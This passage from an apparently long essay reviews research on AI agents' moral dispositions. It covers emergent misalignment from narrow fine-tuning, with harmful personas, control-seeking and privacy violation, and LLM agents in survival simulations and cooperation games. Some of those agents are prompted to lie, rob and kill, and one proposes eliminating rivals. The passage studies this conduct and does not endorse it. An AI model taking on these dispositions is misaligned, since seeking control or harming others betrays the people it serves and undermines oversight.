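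Researchers disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. One explanation, which *Follow the Gradient* summarises, is that a model can fit the examples either by learning only to write bad code or by becoming harmful in general. The general solution fits the examples better and is more stable, so training tends to find it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules to reach another solution. None produced a clearly better-behaved model that had learned the narrow task equally well. They also found that the model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

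Another explanation is that fine-tuning activates representations of harmful characters that the model learned from its original training text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this by changing a few directions in the model's internal activity that represent personas. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model with no harmful fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, and adding them more strongly had a larger effect.

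One internal change affects the model's advice, honesty and stated preferences together, which comes closer to showing a changed disposition than anything in the studies of games. A learned pattern of answers about code would not explain this. But the disposition may not be new. If the model already had the persona before fine-tuning, the training mostly changed how often the model adopts it, which would also explain why most of its answers remain acceptable.

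Models can also learn more than one harmful character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations. It adds that the rival explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another. Misaligned models do seem to share some internal mechanisms. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three of the five most important attention heads, the components that move information between words, were in the same places in every misaligned model.

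Training a model to be selfish in a game may not carry the same risk. Defecting is a legitimate move in a game, much as insecure code is a legitimate example in a security course, so the training need not imply a harmful character. Researchers could test this by asking the selfish and moral copies of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 the questions from the misalignment studies. They could also measure whether the copies differ along the persona directions outside a game. If they don't differ, the training probably taught them little beyond how to play.

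## Language-model agents told what to value

A designer can also write an agent's values into its instructions, so that the same model can be generous in one run and ruthless in the next without further training. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* to fill a simulated hunter-gatherer society with four types of agent, and recorded which types had survivors at the end.

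### Four dispositions in a hunter-gatherer society

The types follow the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle of moral concern, which begins with oneself and widens to family and then to others. The table summarises the instructions.

| Type | Whom it helps | How it may treat others |
|---|---|---|
| **Universal** | Everyone, including agents that have hurt it | Never robs or fights, but may stop cooperating with those who harm it |
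| **Reciprocal** | Its family, and universal or reciprocal agents who treat it fairly | No ban on robbing or fighting |
| **Kin-focused** | Its family only | May rob, attack or kill outsiders for its family's benefit |
| **Selfish** | Nobody, not even its own children | May lie, steal, manipulate or fight to get resources |

The selfish agent is amoral in the sense used so far. The kin-focused agent is moral toward its relatives and amoral toward everyone else.

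Each run starts with eight agents, two of each type, all using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Each agent begins with 20 units of health, loses some at every step, and dies at zero or of old age. Agents can collect plants, hunt, reproduce, send messages, give health to another agent, rob, fight, or do nothing. They can collect up to three plants at a time, and each plant provides 3 units. An animal provides about 13, but killing one reliably in a single round takes around four hunters, and whoever strikes the last blow gets all the food and decides whether to share it. A parent loses 10 units when it has a child, which starts with only 3 and inherits the parent's type.

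Before acting, an agent reads its own condition, the state of the other agents and the events of the last 15 steps. It then updates a structured memory, with entries for each hunt, each other agent, its family, its plans for children and any lessons learned. From these it makes a short plan and picks an action. The agent then gets a second prompt to check that its facts are right and that its reasoning is faithful to its moral type, and only the revised answer takes effect.

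### Which types survived

In the baseline setting, food was plentiful, agents exchanged two rounds of messages before each round of hunting and gathering, and they could see each other's types. Each of the other settings changed one of these conditions. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80. Several types could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
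|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of messages | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality lead to the most stable survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. The totals fit this conclusion, but they combine very different settings. In the baseline setting, kin-focused agents, which care only about their relatives, did best, and reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones. The researchers repeated only this setting with other models, and kin-focused agents were the dominant type in 6 of 8 runs with GPT-5-mini, 7 of 8 with Qwen-3.5 and 5 of 8 with Kimi-K2.5.

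The case for reciprocal morality is even weaker if the labels on the paper's run-by-run charts are right. By those labels, reciprocal agents survived in only 6 of the 20 runs, including one with a single round of messages and none with hidden types. Universal agents survived in 11 runs, and the figures for the other two types are unchanged. All agents died in two runs.

The runs are also too few to support fine comparisons. Even in the baseline, where kin-focused agents survived in 6 runs and selfish agents in 2, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time if both types were equally likely to survive and did so independently. The settings with four runs can reveal only very large differences.

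The selfish agents have a handicap that has little to do with how they treat strangers, because their instructions rule out feeding their children and a newborn with 3 units of health usually needs feeding. Spronck and Berendsen's evolved societies died out for the same reason when children were weak and parents had no instinct to share. Zhou and colleagues wanted to keep selfish agents distinct from kin-focused ones, so they modelled the selfish agents on fish and other animals that have many young and leave them to fend for themselves. But those animals have far more offspring than the one or two that most agents managed. The general instructions also told every agent that its ultimate measure of success was the spread of its family's genes, which gives even a selfish agent a reason to feed its children.

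The kin-focused type partly controls for this, since it feeds its children but doesn't care about outsiders. In the baseline, caring for family seems to have helped, while caring about a wider group gave no further advantage. When food or messages were scarce, the kin-focused agents died out in every run. In one run with a single round of messages, a kin-focused parent's health fell from 15 to 5 when it had a child. The parent gave the child 2 units, failed to find enough plants, and starved. The child died soon afterwards.

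### Mutual attacks and the cost of judging others

Zhou and colleagues propose two mechanisms that they did not write into the rules. In the first, selfish agents destroy one another. In a run with scarce food, a selfish agent reasoned at step 2 that the other selfish agent was its most dangerous rival because both wanted the same thing. It attacked that agent for several rounds, while the victim tried to arrange hunts with the moral agents, who ignored it.

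But the selfish agents had other enemies in that run. At step 1, before either of them had harmed anyone, a reciprocal agent called them threats and wrote to the others, "We should coordinate to eliminate them after we build up HP." A kin-focused agent killed the weakened victim at step 10, and the coalition killed the attacker at step 15. The selfish agents' aggression toward each other made these killings easier, but both might have died without it. The researchers describe killings as rare even in this setting. When they ran a society of only selfish agents, its population grew quickly and then almost died out. They attribute this to the agents' failure to hunt together once plants ran short, an explanation that doesn't depend on attacks.

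The second mechanism is the time and error involved in moral judgment. An agent that helps only trustworthy partners has to work out who they are, and it may reject an ally by mistake. A universal agent helps everyone, so it avoids most of this work. It is also never hostile, so others quickly learn to trust it. The runs with hidden types support this explanation, because universal agents survived in all four. Selfish families passed as cooperative at first and lasted about 30 steps longer than they did with visible types. Eventually the others remembered that these families never shared, stopped hunting with them, and left them to starve.

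The agents are transparent in Gauthier's sense when their types are visible, and translucent at best when their types are hidden. Gauthier's argument implies that hiding types should hurt conditional cooperators most, and the charts suggest that it does. But with half as many message rounds, universal agents survived in two of four runs, the same proportion as in the baseline. If judging others is the main burden, universal agents should have gained from this change too, since the other types had less chance to find out whom to trust.

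The memory format may also have encouraged some of this behaviour. After every hunt, each agent had to record whether the winner had shared fairly and whether it was a free rider. If the winner had not shared within three steps, the format directed the agent to start planning retaliation. The researchers note that no type received privileged strategic information, but their format still put selfish agents at a disadvantage by having every agent record unfairness and plan revenge.

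### The objection that an instructed disposition is role-play

To check that the agents behaved according to their types, Zhou and colleagues had a larger model, GPT-5, guess each agent's type from its conduct. Its accuracy was 0.89, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 0.78 without the long-term memory, 0.84 without the self-check, and 0.67 without any of the added steps. Two rewordings of the prompts made almost no difference.

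This is good evidence that the agents followed their instructions, but much weaker evidence that they valued anything. A sceptic would say that GPT-5-mini was playing four characters and that GPT-5 recognised them. Zhou and colleagues accept part of this. They describe the individual agents' behaviour as instruction-following and claim only that the prompts did not specify what would happen to the population.

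A role-playing agent can still be moral in the sense used so far. The moral food-store program also got its concern for others from its designers. If a universal agent gives health to a starving neighbour because the neighbour is starving, the neighbour's need has affected its choice, and it matters little to the neighbour that the concern came from a prompt. The agent here is the model together with its prompt, so a different prompt makes a different agent. Someone who thinks a moral agent must hold its values independently would object, but the same objection applies to most of the agents in earlier simulations.

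The objection is a more serious problem for the comparison between the types. A model that plays a selfish character may do what selfish characters do in stories, even when this does not serve its interests. Under the published settings, a robbery between agents of equal strength succeeds 60% of the time. Each attempt uses 1 unit and a success takes 3, so robbery gains 0.8 units on average, before any revenge. Collecting plants can gain 9. A fight uses 1 unit and yields no food. Killing a rival may help later if food is scarce, but a calculating egoist would have good reason not to start a fight at step 2 in front of six potential hunting partners. The selfish agents may therefore be closer to fictional villains than to amoral agents.

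The language model may also have learned what outcomes to expect, since its training text presumably includes fables in which greed leads to ruin and textbooks that explain how cooperation evolves. Zhou and colleagues note that their results broadly agree with established theories of kin selection and reciprocity. In older simulations, such agreement would support the simulation, but here the agents may have learned the theories beforehand. The labels could have a similar effect. When types were visible, each agent could read that another was "selfish", and the reciprocal agent that proposed the killings at step 1 had hardly any other information.

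Researchers could test these explanations by replacing the labels with neutral codes, or the characters with plain weights on each agent's own and others' health. A more revealing test would make selfishness an advantage, with animals that one hunter can kill and children that can feed themselves. If selfish agents still died out, the cause would be more the story than the environment. Researchers could also test whether the same types survive without the self-check, since the paper reports only the self-check's effect on how recognisable the agents were.

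### Moral framing without an assigned type

Another approach is to give the agent no moral type and see whether it responds to moral considerations in its situation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* did this with the MoralSim framework, which puts the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game into business settings. In one, the agent runs a company that can train its language model on data that respects users' privacy or on data that violates it. If 100 users are available and both companies respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal reduces the total and each gets 30.

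In the other two settings, partners can misreport the earnings they have agreed to pool, and manufacturers can save money by harming the environment. A neutral version of each game has no moral context. The researchers gave the agents no explicit goal. In the main experiments, each agent faced a partner that, unknown to the agent, always cooperated or always defected, so cooperating could never increase the agent's earnings in later rounds. The table shows how often nine models cooperated. For the public goods game, it shows the share of money that each model contributed.

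| Model | Neutral version | Moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more when the game had a moral setting, and gave up payoff by doing so. The comparison is between each model's own results in the two versions, so differences in size or training cannot explain the change. The models have since been superseded, but the method remains useful because it shows that the same system can behave almost like an egoist in an abstract game and much more morally in a concrete one. Qwen3-235B behaved much like an amoral agent in both games.

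The size of the effect varied with the situation. All the models cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game for them. Cooperation was highest for most models when defection meant breaking a contract with a partner, and lowest when it meant violating users' privacy. The researchers find this notable because the victims in the privacy case are outside the game. They suggest that the models were responding to the relationship between the players, who are partners in the contract case and competitors in the privacy case. If so, a model's cooperation may reflect loyalty to a partner more than concern about harm.

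Loaded words may also account for part of the change, since labelling an option "privacy-violating" implies that it is wrong. Describing the same harm in plain terms would test this. Rewording that kept the moral content changed cooperation by an average of only 1.8 percentage points, but the researchers tried it with just two models and two configurations. The design also still involves some role-play, because the agent acts as a chief executive, and a model may strongly associate that role with certain behaviour.

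### Small sacrifices in a crowded city

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) also assigned no moral type to the agents in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*. Their 225 agents choose where to live among nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 each. An agent's reward depends on ρ, the share of places in its neighbourhood that are filled. The reward is 2ρ when ρ is at most one half and 1.5 − ρ when it is higher, so everyone does best when each neighbourhood has 25 residents. Slight crowding lowers the reward less than slight emptiness does, which gives agents a reason to stay in neighbourhoods that are too full.

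Suppose one neighbourhood has 26 residents, who get 0.98 each, and another has 23, who get 0.92 each. An agent that moves from the first to the second drops from 0.98 to 0.96. The 25 residents who stay gain 0.02 each and its 23 new neighbours gain 0.04 each, so the total rises by 1.40. Li and colleagues call a move like this, which leaves the mover worse off but raises the total, an altruistic sacrifice. They group it with moves that help others without hurting the mover, and contrast both with egoistic moves, which lower the total without leaving the mover worse off. The percentages below are shares of all moves. In half of the simulations, agents could also post and like messages on a public board.

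| Model | Altruistic, no board | Egoistic, no board | Altruistic, board | Egoistic, board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| o3-mini | 0.0% | 54.5% | 0.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 22.2% | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0.0% | 63.6% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues call the first three models "Adaptive Egoists", which become more altruistic under social influence, and the last three "Altruistic Optimizers", which put the group first by default. Only the Altruistic Optimizers reached the ideal distribution, and they did so every time.

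The difference between the models is real, but the evidence does not show that it is altruism. The researchers defined a collective reward alongside the personal one in the instructions, and in the main experiments they asked each agent to consider both. Results were similar when they removed that request but still defined the collective reward. In both versions, the models were choosing between two goals that the researchers had supplied, which is different from developing concern for others unprompted.

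The sacrifices were also small, and sometimes short-lived. In one DeepSeek-R1 example, an agent accepted a drop in reward from 0.98 to 0.96, but had the maximum of 1 by the next step because the whole city had become balanced. An egoistic agent that looked one step further ahead might have made the same move. A test could distinguish altruism from foresight by making the move leave the agent permanently worse off.

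The labels sort moves by their effects, so a mistake can be taken for a deliberate choice. Qwen2.5-7B, supposedly an egoist, made no egoistic moves without the board, but a third of its moves hurt both itself and the group. This small model may have been bad at the arithmetic. Some of the percentages may also be based on very few moves. Those for Gemini without the board are exactly what 13 moves, seven of them altruistic, would produce.

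### Whether the agents respond to incentives

An agent that gives weight to others' welfare should change its behaviour when its help stops being useful. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, of the kind companies might run in large numbers, in a ten-round game for six players who start with 40 units each. Each round, every player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, everyone loses everything with probability *p*.

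An equal share of the target is 20 units. If the other five players pay their share, a player that also pays keeps 20 for certain, while one that pays nothing can expect 40(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk. With no risk, paying gains the player nothing. At a risk of 10%, paying nothing is better by 36 to 20, and at 90%, paying is better by 20 to 4. The better choice changes at 50%. The group as a whole also does best by paying nothing below 50% and exactly 120 above it, so an egoist and an agent concerned for everyone's payoff should both change their behaviour at that point.

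The table shows the average total each player paid when all six used the same model. In the last three columns, the prompt stated that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk | Average of 10% and 90% risk | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
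| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Without a stated goal, four of the five models paid about as much when there was no risk of disaster as when disaster was likely. Neither concern for others nor self-interest can explain this, since the payments helped nobody. Strong aversion to risk could explain paying at 10% risk, but not at zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

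When told to be selfish, most of the models stopped paying at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then behaved roughly as an egoist should, paying little at 10% risk and its full share at 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went back to paying 20 whenever there was any risk. Removing the moral language from the prompt without adding a goal had little effect at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues did not try telling the models to care about the group, so the improvement at zero risk may come from having any clear goal, selfish or not.

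When the researchers asked separately which strategy paid more at each level of risk, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were usually right, yet they kept paying the same amount in the game. Agents told what to value may also fail to act on what they can work out. A language model told to be selfish, for example, may know what would serve its interests and still choose an equal split or attack as a villain would.

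The agents did respond to one another. In games with five scripted partners who each paid a fixed amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92% of the variation in what four of the models paid, while the risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. But the models often responded poorly. Of 1,000 games with scripted partners, they played only 186 perfectly, and in all of those the best strategy was to pay exactly the fair share. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying large amounts after the pool had reached its target or could no longer reach it.

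These habits also affected which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to pay less than its partners and often skipped the last payment, causing the group to fail. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, and the switch between models occurred at only seven or eight agents. Zhou and colleagues' mixed societies all started with eight agents, so running them with 30 or 100 could well change which disposition survives.
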